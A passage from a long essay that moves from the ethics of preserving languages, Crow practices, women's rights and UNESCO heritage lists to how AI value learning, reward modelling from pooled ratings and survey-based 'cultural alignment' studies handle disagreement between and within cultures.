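There is some evidence that medicinal knowledge could be lost along with languages. In 2021 Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants, recorded among speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. More than three quarters of these uses appeared in only one language. That may exaggerate how much knowledge is unique, because researchers may never have asked neighbouring groups about the same uses. The recorded uses are also not necessarily effective, and people can keep using a plant after they change languages, as long as someone shows them which plant it is.

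Jürgen Habermas, replying to Taylor, argued that we cannot conserve cultures the way we conserve species. A culture, unlike a species, continues only if enough young people find it worth taking up, and a state that guaranteed this would take away their freedom to refuse. He is right about guarantees, but conservationists mostly protect habitats, and a state can do something similar for a culture by paying for bilingual schools and broadcasts, which speakers may then use or ignore.

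Public support can also do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage* (2018) describes a bronze canoe by Bill Reid, an artist of Haida and Scottish ancestry, which became a national symbol and appeared on Canada's twenty-dollar note. Another Haida artist, Michael Nicoll Yahgulanaas, worried that this official recognition would "set Haida aesthetic culture in amber" by fixing what Haida art is supposed to look like. The philosopher Dominic Lopes calls this "Medusa syndrome", a term he took from Appiah.

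### Redress for forced loss

Many communities did not freely give up their languages. Canada, the United States and Australia took Indigenous children from their families and punished them for speaking their own languages. A state that did this owes the group something, even if the group's culture offers the world no rare knowledge and its members have plenty of options in English. Patten reports Booth's related point that peoples absorbed into an empire against their will may still have strong claims today.

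If a government took away a people's control over how their children grew up, giving back that control, with money to use it, comes closer to undoing the wrong than sending each person a cheque. This is one reply to the objection that the state owes a debt to people, not to a culture, and could pay it in money or land. The victims' descendants may not want to revive anything, but they could decline to take part. Jeffers goes further and argues that members can have a duty to preserve their culture as resistance to colonialism and racism, though this is a lot to ask of people who have already borne most of the harm.

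Glen Coulthard, a Dene political theorist, distrusts redress that depends on the state's recognition because he thinks it leaves colonial power in place. He thinks Indigenous peoples should put their effort into reviving their own practices. This may be difficult without public money.

### The Crow after the buffalo

A people can also lose the setting that gave their practices a point. Plenty Coups, the last of the great Crow chiefs, told a white writer in the 1920s about his early life but would say little about the reservation years. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened."

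In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks what it would mean if this were literally true. A Crow warrior earned honour by "counting coup", for example by striking an armed enemy with a stick before harming him. He could also plant his coup-stick in the ground during a battle, which meant he would not retreat past it. Much else in Crow life got its meaning from hunting and war. A woman who cooked a meal was also preparing her family for the next hunt or fight. Once the Crow lived on a reservation and the United States had stopped the raiding, no one could count coup, so a Crow man in 1890 could neither succeed nor fail as a warrior.

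In terms of a value function, the Crow still had their rule for scoring lives, but they could no longer do the deeds that scored highly, and the rule gave little guidance on the deeds that were still possible. An observer who asked them about their values might have found no change.

Plenty Coups nevertheless led his people through this period with some success, and they kept part of their land. He relied on a dream from his boyhood, in which a storm flattened a forest and spared only the tree of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, because he was committed to the idea that something good would come before he had the concepts to say what it would be. He also had to find a new meaning for courage, which now included going to school and negotiating in Washington.

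Lear bases much of his account on one sentence, which reached him through an interpreter and a white author. Plenty Coups may have been too sad to say more. Lear accepts this possibility and says he is exploring what the chief might have meant. His account is still plausible because it fits what happened to particular practices. The Crow had used their Sun Dance to seek visions of revenge in war, and they held the last one in about 1875. When they took up the dance again in 1941, they learned it from the Shoshone and danced it for other purposes, such as healing.

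### Practices that burden women

Some members of a culture lose more when it stays the same than when it changes. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk that shares its title with her best-known essay, Susan Moller Okin argues that protecting a group's culture often means protecting men's power over women.

The 1997 essay begins with France, which in the 1980s quietly let immigrant men bring in several wives. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, many said polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in a small French flat. France later decided to recognise only one wife per man, which left the other wives and their children worse off. Officials made both decisions without finding out what the women wanted.

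In her talk Okin concentrates on divorce. In Israel, Orthodox law governs the marriages of all Jews, and a wife is free only when her husband gives her a document called a *get*. If he refuses, she can't remarry, and any children she has with another man are not allowed to marry most other Jews. Some husbands demand money for the *get*. Okin uses an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman to explain why unequal divorce rules matter even in marriages that last. Someone who can leave easily has more say while they stay, so the husband has more power in arguments about where to live or how to spend money.

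Defenders of such rules say that women also gain from the survival of their community. Okin thinks women should not have to choose between their community and their rights, since men seldom face that choice. She would require any group that wants special rights from a liberal state to first make its marriage law equal for women and men. In her reply to critics, she denies that she wants to extinguish any culture and agrees that most cultures can change a great deal and survive.

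Many women defend the rules that burden them. Okin argues that older women have spent their lives under these rules and often owe their standing to having followed them, so governments should consult young women in particular. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh found this patronising. He described Muslim girls in Europe who wore a headscarf partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how to treat them, and so used a tradition while changing it. Okin had noticed that young women disagreed among themselves about headscarves, so consulting them wouldn't always settle the question.

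The Canadian philosopher Monique Deveaux starts from women who want to stay in their culture and change its rules. She studied customary marriage in South Africa, where many women accepted some parts of the institution and wanted a say over others. After long consultations with chiefs, lawyers and women's groups, a 1998 law gave wives equal status and equal property rights. It kept bridewealth, the payment from the groom's family to the bride's, and let a man take another wife if a court approved a contract about the property. Okin would probably not have allowed polygamy. But the law reflected what South African women had asked for better than an outsider's draft would have, even though the poorest rural women had little chance to take part in the consultations.

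Who makes the change also matters. In *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State* (2001), Spinner-Halev agrees with feminists that group rights often amount to rights for a group's male leaders. But he thinks a state that has oppressed a group should be slow to force reforms on it, unless people are suffering serious physical harm.

India illustrates the difficulty. In 1985 its Supreme Court ordered a Muslim lawyer to support the wife he had divorced after more than 40 years of marriage. Many Muslims were furious that a mostly Hindu state was interpreting their law, and in 1986 parliament passed a law restricting divorced Muslim women's claims to support. Okin says this law ended their right to support, but the Court decided in 2001 that a husband must still make fair provision for his former wife's future. In 2017 the Court struck down a form of instant divorce in a case Muslim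 women had brought themselves.

### Who applies UNESCO's filter

UNESCO's *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003) covers practices, skills and knowledge that communities recognise as their heritage, but excludes anything incompatible with international human rights agreements, mutual respect among communities, or sustainable development.

Governments apply this filter first, because they list the heritage on their territory and decide what to nominate. The *Operational Directives for the Implementation of the Convention* (2016), as reproduced by CRIHAP, a heritage training centre in Beijing, require a state seeking a place on the urgent safeguarding list to show that the heritage it nominates meets the convention's definition. Under the same directives, an Evaluation Body of six experts and six non-governmental organisations then makes a recommendation.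 A committee of 24 states makes the decision.

Under UNESCO's 2003 convention, a minority can't nominate its own festival if its government is unwilling. The convention asks states to involve communities but doesn't define "community". In *Definitions and Glossaries for UNESCO's 2003 Convention*, Smeets counts only three definitions in the whole convention.

The committee approves nearly all the nominations that reach it. AzerNEWS's *UNESCO opens 21st intangible cultural heritage session in China* reports that the committee had 64 files to consider at the session that ended in December 2026, and Qazinform's *UNESCO adds 60 new elements to Intangible Cultural Heritage List* reports that it approved 60, including Chinese cuisine and Barbadian road tennis. The lists now have 903 entries from 161 countries. Governments probably do most of the filtering earlier, by not nominating practices that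 might embarrass them.

In 2019 the committee removed the carnival in Aalst, Belgium, from UNESCO's intangible heritage list. One float had shown Orthodox Jews with hooked noses and bags of money. A UNESCO press release, which the Simon Wiesenthal Centre reproduces, cites repeated racist and antisemitic displays. Belgium's equality body had found that the float broke no law, according to VRT NWS's *Aalst Carnival could be scrapped from UNESCO's Intangible World Heritage list*. VRT NWS's *Aalst moves to take carnival off UNESCO intangible heritage list* reports that the mayor had already wanted to leave the list, but there was no procedure for doing so. DW's *UNESCO pulls Belgian carnival from heritage list* (2019) quotes a UNESCO official as saying that the town could continue its festival, but not under UNESCO's name. The filter thus determines what UNESCO honours and leaves what people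 may do to national law.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five questions about any part of a culture: whom it harms, who wants to keep it, whether people could get it back if they lost it, what else depends on it, and whether outsiders are forcing it to change. The table applies these questions to the Crow language, which few children now learn at home, to the Aalst carnival, and to the rule that only a husband can grant a Jewish divorce.

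| Test | Crow language | Aalst carnival | Husband's consent to divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it harm? | Nobody, though learning it takes time | Jews, when floats mock them | Wives whose husbands refuse |
| Who wants to keep it? | Many Crow, though parents often speak English at home | Many townspeople, including the mayor | Orthodox rabbis and many believers of both sexes, but not the trapped wives |
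| Could people get it back? | With great difficulty | Fairly easily, within living memory | Yes, because it is written down |
| What depends on it? | Songs, prayers, stories and jokes | Friendships and months of shared work, but hardly on one float | Whom people and their children may marry |
| Are outsiders forcing the change? | They did, through English-only schools | UNESCO withdrew only its name | They would be, if a secular parliament rewrote the rule |

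The language has the best case for help, and all five reasons for preservation support it to some degree. The carnival also has a good case once we separate it from the float. People in Aalst can mock the powerful and build floats with their friends all winter without caricaturing Jews.

The divorce rule does badly on the test of harm. The tests of dependence and force matter more for how to change it than for whether to change it. Believers have changed it before. Okin recalls that about a thousand years ago a rabbi named Gershom ruled that a man could not have several wives or divorce a wife without her consent, and Judaism survived. Some Orthodox rabbis now ask couples to sign an agreement before the wedding that makes refusal expensive for the husband. Since 1995, Israel's rabbinical courts have also been able to jail a husband who defies an order to grant a divorce. Both measures help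 some women, but a divorce still requires the husband's consent.

### Where the tests conflict

Reversibility can conflict with what people want now. Suppose learning a language places a burden of 2 on today's children, on some scale, and there is a 40 per cent chance that their grandchildren will want it, in which case it will be worth 10 to them. Teaching it has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. If the grandchildren could revive the language after it died with a burden of 3, letting it go would have an expected value of 0.4 × (10 − 3) = 2.8, so waiting would be better. If the burden of reviving it were 9, waiting would be worth only 0.4, so teaching it now would be better.

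How much is lost when a language dies depends largely on records. Wampanoag, a language of Massachusetts, had had no speakers for more than a century when the linguist Jessie Little Doe Baird and others began to rebuild it in the 1990s, with the help of a Wampanoag Bible from 1663. Her daughter grew up speaking it. Many endangered languages have no such book, so recording them is a cheap way to keep revival possible, and it commits no child to anything. Deciding whether to teach them is harder because it means adding up the interests of different people, and the children who would have to learn the language may have no interest in what their grandchildren would like.

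The tests on harm and force also conflict, most sharply where the government that wants to end a cruel rule has itself treated the group cruelly. Waiting for members to reform the rule respects the group, but the women bound by the rule have to live with it until then. In India, the Supreme Court ruled against instant divorce 32 years after its 1985 order. Outsiders can help by paying for lawyers, shelters and schools that members can use to press for change themselves, though leaders may call that interference too.

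Important parts of a culture can depend on a harmful practice. A government that ended cattle raiding among the Turkana, for example, would save many lives. But if young Turkana men earn respect and the means to marry by raiding, some of them could end up like Plenty Coups, alive but with nothing to do that counts. This doesn't justify letting the raids continue, but it is a reason to ask the herders, before the raids end, what brave men will do afterwards.

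## How AI value learning deals with many cultures

Some AI researchers want machines to learn what people value, an approach called value learning, because nobody could write a complete list of human values into a program. *Value Learning*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, credits the approach to Daniel Dewey, who proposed in 2011 that a machine should start with a pool of possible value functions and give each one a probability. The machine scores an action with every function, averages the scores weighted by probability, and revises the probabilities as it learns more about people.

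Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.6 to a function that ranks family harmony first and 0.4 to one that ranks free choice first. If everyone shares one set of values, further observation should move the 0.6 towards 1 or 0. But if six people in ten put harmony first and four put choice first, further observation won't settle which function is right, because 0.6 is the share of people who put harmony first. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a machine built to resolve its uncertainty about one set of human values will treat lasting disagreement between people as a lack of evidence.

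### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to say what "human values" could mean for everyone at once is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is really in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, since he would choose box B if he knew the facts.

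Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by working out humanity's volition in the same way. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the predicted wishes that agreed with each other.

Agreement here doesn't mean a majority. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, and it would take less agreement to stop something than to bring it about. Where people's improved wishes diverged, the AI would leave options open. If the whole prediction proved too chaotic, it would shut down safely. (Yudkowsky added, before he had finished the essay, that most of these rules might not belong in the starting design, because they could make it too hard to replace.)

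The plan relies on a hope that people's values converge when they know more and reflect longer. Yudkowsky did not treat this as certain, and thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find. But the AI could do little for people unless their wishes came to agree on many things. Better information would remove some disagreements, such as those between Northtown and Southtown if the towns differ only in the quality of their care homes. It might not remove the disagreement Brandt reported between the Hopi and other Americans over the suffering of birds.

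The condition that people grow up together matters most for cultures. If, as Patten argues, a common upbringing is what makes people members of one culture, an AI that imagined everyone growing up together would merge the world's cultures before checking whether they agreed. The result might also depend on whose schools and languages the AI included in that upbringing. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. Each might come to care about the other's goal after growing up in the other's society, and neither would have made a mistake about the facts.

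Yudkowsky also worried that if 80 per cent of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, and nothing in his design ruled this out. He refused to add a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong and did not think programmers should decide such things for everyone. He was willing to consider a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI but not steer it. He also considered giving each individual their own wish, but rejected that as a starting point because a collective process could later leave individuals alone, whereas a purely individual one could never become collective.

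### With which humans?

Other writers on AI have started from the fact that people disagree. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a chapter of his book *Human Compatible* (2019) to the problems that people's conflicting preferences would cause for a machine that served them all. He leaned towards adding the preferences up, much as Harsanyi had proposed. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than for the one true morality.

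In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought researchers usually pictured aligning AI with either a single user or all of humanity, and neglected the groups in between. He imagined a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot can't please them all, even if the family belongs to a single culture.

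One reader replied that an AI could still do things that would please almost everyone, such as curing cancer. Miller doubted that agreement went very far, because billions of people, he said, think death is natural and good, and might regard an AI that greatly extended human life as evil. But he accepted that most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, and assault as worse than theft. Both points fit the evidence from Curry's 60 societies, where broad agreement left many specific choices open. Patients could each decide whether to take a cure that an AI had found, but the robot has to set one bedtime for the toddler.

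### Training on pooled ratings

Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which doesn't require them to predict anyone's improved wishes. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict people's choices as well as possible. They then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores.

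The usual formula is the one inverse reinforcement learning uses for noisily rational people, with the scores of the two answers replacing the values of sharing and cooking. It treats the raters as people who all have the same values but sometimes make mistakes.

If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer answer B, the reward model has to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to predict their choices. The gap would be the same if every rater picked A six times in ten. The scores are therefore the same whether two cultures firmly disagree or one culture finds the choice difficult.

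A system that maximises this reward gives everyone A every time. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from how the chatbot behaved before this stage of training. If it used to give the two answers equally often, a penalty with a weight of 1 would lead it to give A 60 per cent of the time, and a weight of 0.1 would raise that to 98 per cent. Engineers choose this weight mainly to keep the chatbot's writing from deteriorating, but in this example it also determines how often the two fifths of people who prefer the other answer get it.

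People's ratings also reflect much besides their values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated several chatbots' answers and explained their ratings. Even in these conversations, only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 per cent factual accuracy. People were hardly more likely to give values as their reason when two answers expressed very different values. They may not always have noticed or reported why they preferred an answer, but a reward model trained on such choices probably learns more about good writing than about their cultures.

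### The voting rule inside the training

A reward model that combines many people's choices is in effect counting votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks answers by their Borda count if raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the model can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. This is equivalent to the rule of 2, 1 and 0 points that produced a three-way tie among the elders, students and merchants.

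Adding a third answer, C, can therefore reverse the order of A and B, for example, if the 60 per cent rank the answers A, B, C and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The chatbot now learns to give B, although most people still prefer A. The majority could prevent this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's count would then fall to 40 per cent, C's would rise to 50, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport what they want. A company's hired raters probably don't think this way, but a government or campaign group that wanted to influence a widely used chatbot might.

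The Borda count also leaves out how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students, mostly from rich families, apply to American universities. The richer students slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20 per cent gain 20 points. Users gain 3.2 points on average when the grants are mentioned, but four in five prefer answers that omit them, so the chatbot learns not to mention them.

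Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly the person felt. The reward model does rank the answers correctly by average benefit if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. But disagreements between cultures are unlikely to follow the same pattern for every answer, since people may agree about recipes and disagree sharply about divorce.

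Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that the standard method can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A, if the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features. Rémi Munos and colleagues had proposed a different method in 2023, which trains a chatbot towards whatever mixture of answers people prefer, on average, to any other mixture. In the table above, this method would always give A, which beats each of the other answers. For the elders, students and merchants, whose majority preferences form a cycle, it would give each of the three options a third of the time. Arrow's theorem implies that any method that turns people's rankings into one ranking has some such drawback, but developers can choose which drawback to accept.

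### Giving chatbots the World Values Survey

Many researchers have tried to find out whose values a finished chatbot expresses by giving it questionnaires designed for people. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers typically compare a model's answers with the average answers from a country's people and call a close match "cultural alignment". Some also tell the model to answer as a person from that country would.

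Sukiennik and colleagues compared ten models with 20 countries on Hofstede's dimensions in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025). The models gave similar answers for all the countries, near the middle of almost every scale and far from the countries' actual scores. A model that answers this way will match any country that scores near the middle, so Sukiennik and colleagues also measured how far each model's answers moved away from the global average.

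Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such studies: that a model's answers stay the same when only the format of the questions changes, that a model which agrees with a culture on a few topics will agree with it on others, and that a model can reliably take on a culture's perspective when told to. All three held up poorly. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, report the result that rewording questions without changing their meaning moved the models' answers as much as telling the models to represent a different culture.

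Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), gives an example from 2022 in which Google's LaMDA model gave conflicting answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". To reduce this problem, Johnson asked the model she tested each survey question in several ways, averaged the results, and corrected for its bias towards certain answers. She also compared the full distribution of its answers with a country's, not just the averages. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands, which does not fit the common belief that such models simply have Western values.

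Libovický found that the method used to get answers from a model can change the conclusion. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models in English, German and Czech, sometimes asking only for a number and sometimes asking for reasons first. He also compared a model's most likely response with the average of many responses drawn at random. The table shows the mean squared difference between the answers of one model, Mistral, and those of the American public, with every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

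| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| American and British publics | 0.009 |
| German and Iranian publics | 0.069 |
| Mistral and Americans: reasons first, many responses | 0.022 |
| Mistral and Americans: number only, many responses | 0.041 |
| Mistral and Americans: number only, most likely response | 0.094 |
| Mistral and Americans: reasons first, most likely response | 0.188 |

A difference of 0.022 is typical between two Western countries and corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. A difference of 0.188 is more than twice that between Germans and Iranians and corresponds to nearly 4 points. One could therefore report that the same model had American values or that it was far from them.

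The best match on averages was also misleading, because the model did not reproduce how Americans' answers to different questions were related. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how each pair of answers was correlated among people in a country, and across repeated runs of a model. On his scale, the correlation patterns of any two countries he compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The version of Mistral that best matched the American averages was 1.62 away from the American pattern. Its answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's were.

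These small models date from 2023 and 2024, and Johnson's are older, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's strongest models would answer. Newer models may well give more consistent answers, but a consistent average can still hide differences among the people it represents.

### Trivia, winks and situations

Oh and colleagues object that researchers often reduce culture to trivia, such as dish names, or to survey scores. They argue that culture also affects tasks that seem neutral. A Korean who emails a superior often begins with a remark about the season, and a test of email writing based on English examples may mark this down as padding. They also warn against treating a position that is common in a culture as the position of the whole culture. ChatGPT tended to discuss gun control in terms of individual liberty, a typically American approach, but many Americans care more about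 public safety.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, make a similar criticism and draw on Geertz. They cite a definition of cultural alignment that repeats Tylor's list almost word for word. They think AI researchers should instead aim for "thick outputs", answers that show a grasp of what something means to the people involved, as a thick description distinguishes a wink from a twitch. Since meaning depends on the situation, they conclude that only a particular answer to a particular person can be culturally aligned, not a model as a whole.

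This fits Geertz's view of culture, but it makes progress hard to measure. Orlowski and colleagues suggest having ethnographers study real conversations and having users from different backgrounds judge the answers. But a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs some way to add up thousands of such judgments.

Yao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that situations matter. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and screened them by nationality, language, residence, family background and how they described their own culture. Participants filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. They then chose realistic dilemmas about topics such as family and work, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote the answer they thought best.

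A person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a dilemma about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in dilemmas about law and justice, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity in dilemmas about their own life choices. The true figure may be higher than 53 per cent, because Yao and colleagues used a language model to translate people's own lists of values into Schwartz's ten categories, which probably introduced errors. Even so, a chatbot that had memorised a country's survey profile would be poorly prepared to advise anyone there.

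Similar answers can also rest on different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading false information. The Singaporean cared mainly about accuracy, while the Chinese participant stressed public safety and social order. They might disagree about a true report that caused a panic.

Differences between groups within a culture, such as the young and the old, were nearly as large as differences between the four cultures (0.306 against 0.354 on the scale Yao and colleagues used for the questionnaire). Models playing members of a culture gave less varied answers than the real members did. Their answers also tended to be closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults, and closer to what people thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves, so these simulations would be a biased substitute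 for interviews.

### A separate model for each group

Some developers respond to this disagreement by training or instructing a different model for each culture. They treat cultures as groups with boundaries clear enough to assign every user to one, and they take each group's typical views as its values. Within each group, the majority's views can still override the minority's, just as they do in a pooled model.

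Suppose that 64 per cent of people in one country and 36 per cent in another, equally large, prefer answer A to answer B. The between-group share is then about 0.08, close to the average Desmet and colleagues found between countries. A single model that always gives A satisfies half of all the people. Two national models, one giving A and the other B, raise this to 64 per cent. But more than a third of the people in each country still get the answer they don't want, now presented as their own culture's preference.

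A model for each person would satisfy more people in this example, and developers can already let users state their preferences. Yao and colleagues object that learning each person's values takes a lot of resources, and that many questions also depend on what other people expect. Someone who asks how to refuse an invitation from her boss needs to know what her colleagues will think of the refusal. This is a good reason to teach a model about local norms, but not to give it the values of the local majority, because a person can use knowledge of a norm to break it tactfully.

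Deciding which model a person gets is also a problem. Misael's children grew up partly among the Machiguenga and partly in a Spanish-speaking town, and either model might suit them badly. Adilazuarda and colleagues, whose work Libovický cites, also found in 2025 that training on answers to the World Values Survey could damage the models' factual knowledge and make their representations of different cultures more alike.

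### A model that keeps the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. One version learns an average and a spread, so an answer that everybody finds acceptable and one that people either love or hate can have the same average but very different spreads. The spread doesn't shrink to zero as the model gets more data, because it represents disagreement rather than ignorance. This removes the confusion in Dewey's original scheme.

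They tested the method on ratings from two groups, one asked to prefer helpful answers and the other harmless ones. When they trained the model on each group's ratings separately, differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for one group and 77 per cent for the other. When they mixed the ratings without labelling which group each came from, the figure fell to 53 per cent, so the model had detected that people were judging by different standards. They didn't test whether it could detect differences between cultures.

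Boyd and Richerson's concept of culture, which doesn't require boundaries between cultures, fits this method best. Dissenters remain in the data as part of the spread. But the spread doesn't identify them, so a developer can't tell from it whether people disagree between countries or within families.

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B. If the chatbot gave the answers in those proportions instead of always giving A, supporters of B would get their preferred answer 40 per cent of the time instead of never. But the average person's chance of getting their preferred answer would fall from 60 to 52 per cent, because supporters of A would often get B. A cautious chatbot could instead choose the answer whose critics dislike it least. If the 60 per cent score A at 10, the others score it at 0, and everyone scores a third answer at 5, the cautious chatbot picks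 the third answer, although A's average is 6. This protects dissenters, but if the developer makes the chatbot too cautious, a few people with extreme views can veto almost anything.

For many questions, such as when someone wants to understand a debate about divorce, it would be better for an AI to describe both views and let the person choose. This doesn't work for the household robot, because it can act on only one bedtime.

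### Rules that people agree on

Gabriel's search for fair principles suggests that developers could instead look for rules that people accept for the machine even though their values differ. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model to follow the results. The voters fell into two groups with different opinions. The organisers kept rules that both groups supported and left out rival proposals to put individual liberty or the common good first.

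This approach resembles Benhabib's view of culture as a conversation, although the Americans voted on one another's proposals without discussing them. Dissenters get a say and may accept a rule they dislike because they think the procedure was fair. But people who reject equal voting have less reason to accept the result.

The rules also tend to omit the issues on which people disagree most. A chatbot with no rule about liberty and the common good will still have to answer questions about vaccination and military service, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training. A small group of developers may end up deciding those questions without a vote.

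One reader who replied to Miller suggested using rules that governments have already agreed to. An AI would obey the relevant human authority unless its orders violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another reader answered that governments treat human rights law so loosely that an AI enforcing it rigidly would change the world dramatically. The proposal would still protect dissenters better than the other methods do, since a right applies even when a majority opposes it. It would also overrule some cultures on marriage, religion and the upbringing of children, and people in those cultures could fairly ask who had authorised a company to do that.

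### Appropriateness without convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose giving up the hope that people's values will converge. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they don't write on its behalf. They compare the belief in convergence to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think one can likewise build a theory of safe AI on the assumption that people will always disagree.

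Leibo and colleagues name Yudkowsky's proposal as a leading example of the belief they reject. That is fair to his hopes but a little unfair to his design, which left options open where people's wishes diverged. The main difference is that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out whether a disagreement would disappear on reflection, while Leibo and colleagues want people to manage it with courts, elections, customs and habits of compromise. These have long allowed people to live together without sharing their deepest beliefs.

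An AI should therefore aim to behave appropriately in each context. A joke that is fine from a program that helps comedians write may be unacceptable from one that answers customers' complaints. Leibo and colleagues think that current chatbots are bland because they usually lack information about who is asking or why, so developers have to choose answers that would be safe in the strictest setting.

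They make four recommendations. AI systems should have more information about the situation they are in. Communities should be able to adjust the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. The systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Users, developers, platforms and regulators should each have some authority over the systems, so that nobody controls everything.

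Leibo and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid all this by programming in a few universal principles. People often can't tell which of their own rules are vital for cooperation and which are arbitrary, since others punish them for breaking either kind. This is plausible for someone who knows only one society, much as a Tukanoan cook might not know which steps make her bread safe. But researchers can compare societies, as Curry and colleagues did, and find which rules most of them share. Leibo and colleagues also accept that better information can settle some disagreements. This is hard to reconcile with their refusal to assume that people will converge on any kind of question.

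Their concept of culture is close to Geertz's, because it depends on what people in a setting understand by an act. Yet an AI that learns from approval and disapproval will learn norms, which may not match what people value. In the town where parents choose most of the husbands, such an AI would help the parents arrange marriages and might never learn that most brides would rather have chosen for themselves. Leibo and colleagues rightly say that a society can be stable while many of its members only act as if they agree with its rules, but stability does not necessarily make the town good for its brides.

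The best protection Leibo and colleagues offer such people is divided authority. If each bride had some control over her own assistant, she could ask it in private how other women had persuaded their parents, while the matchmaker's assistant went on recommending suitors. This would work only if the community's power to adjust its members' AI systems did not extend to her private conversations. Her parents might want it to, and Leibo and colleagues leave such disputes to the wider society's institutions, which in this town the parents may well run.
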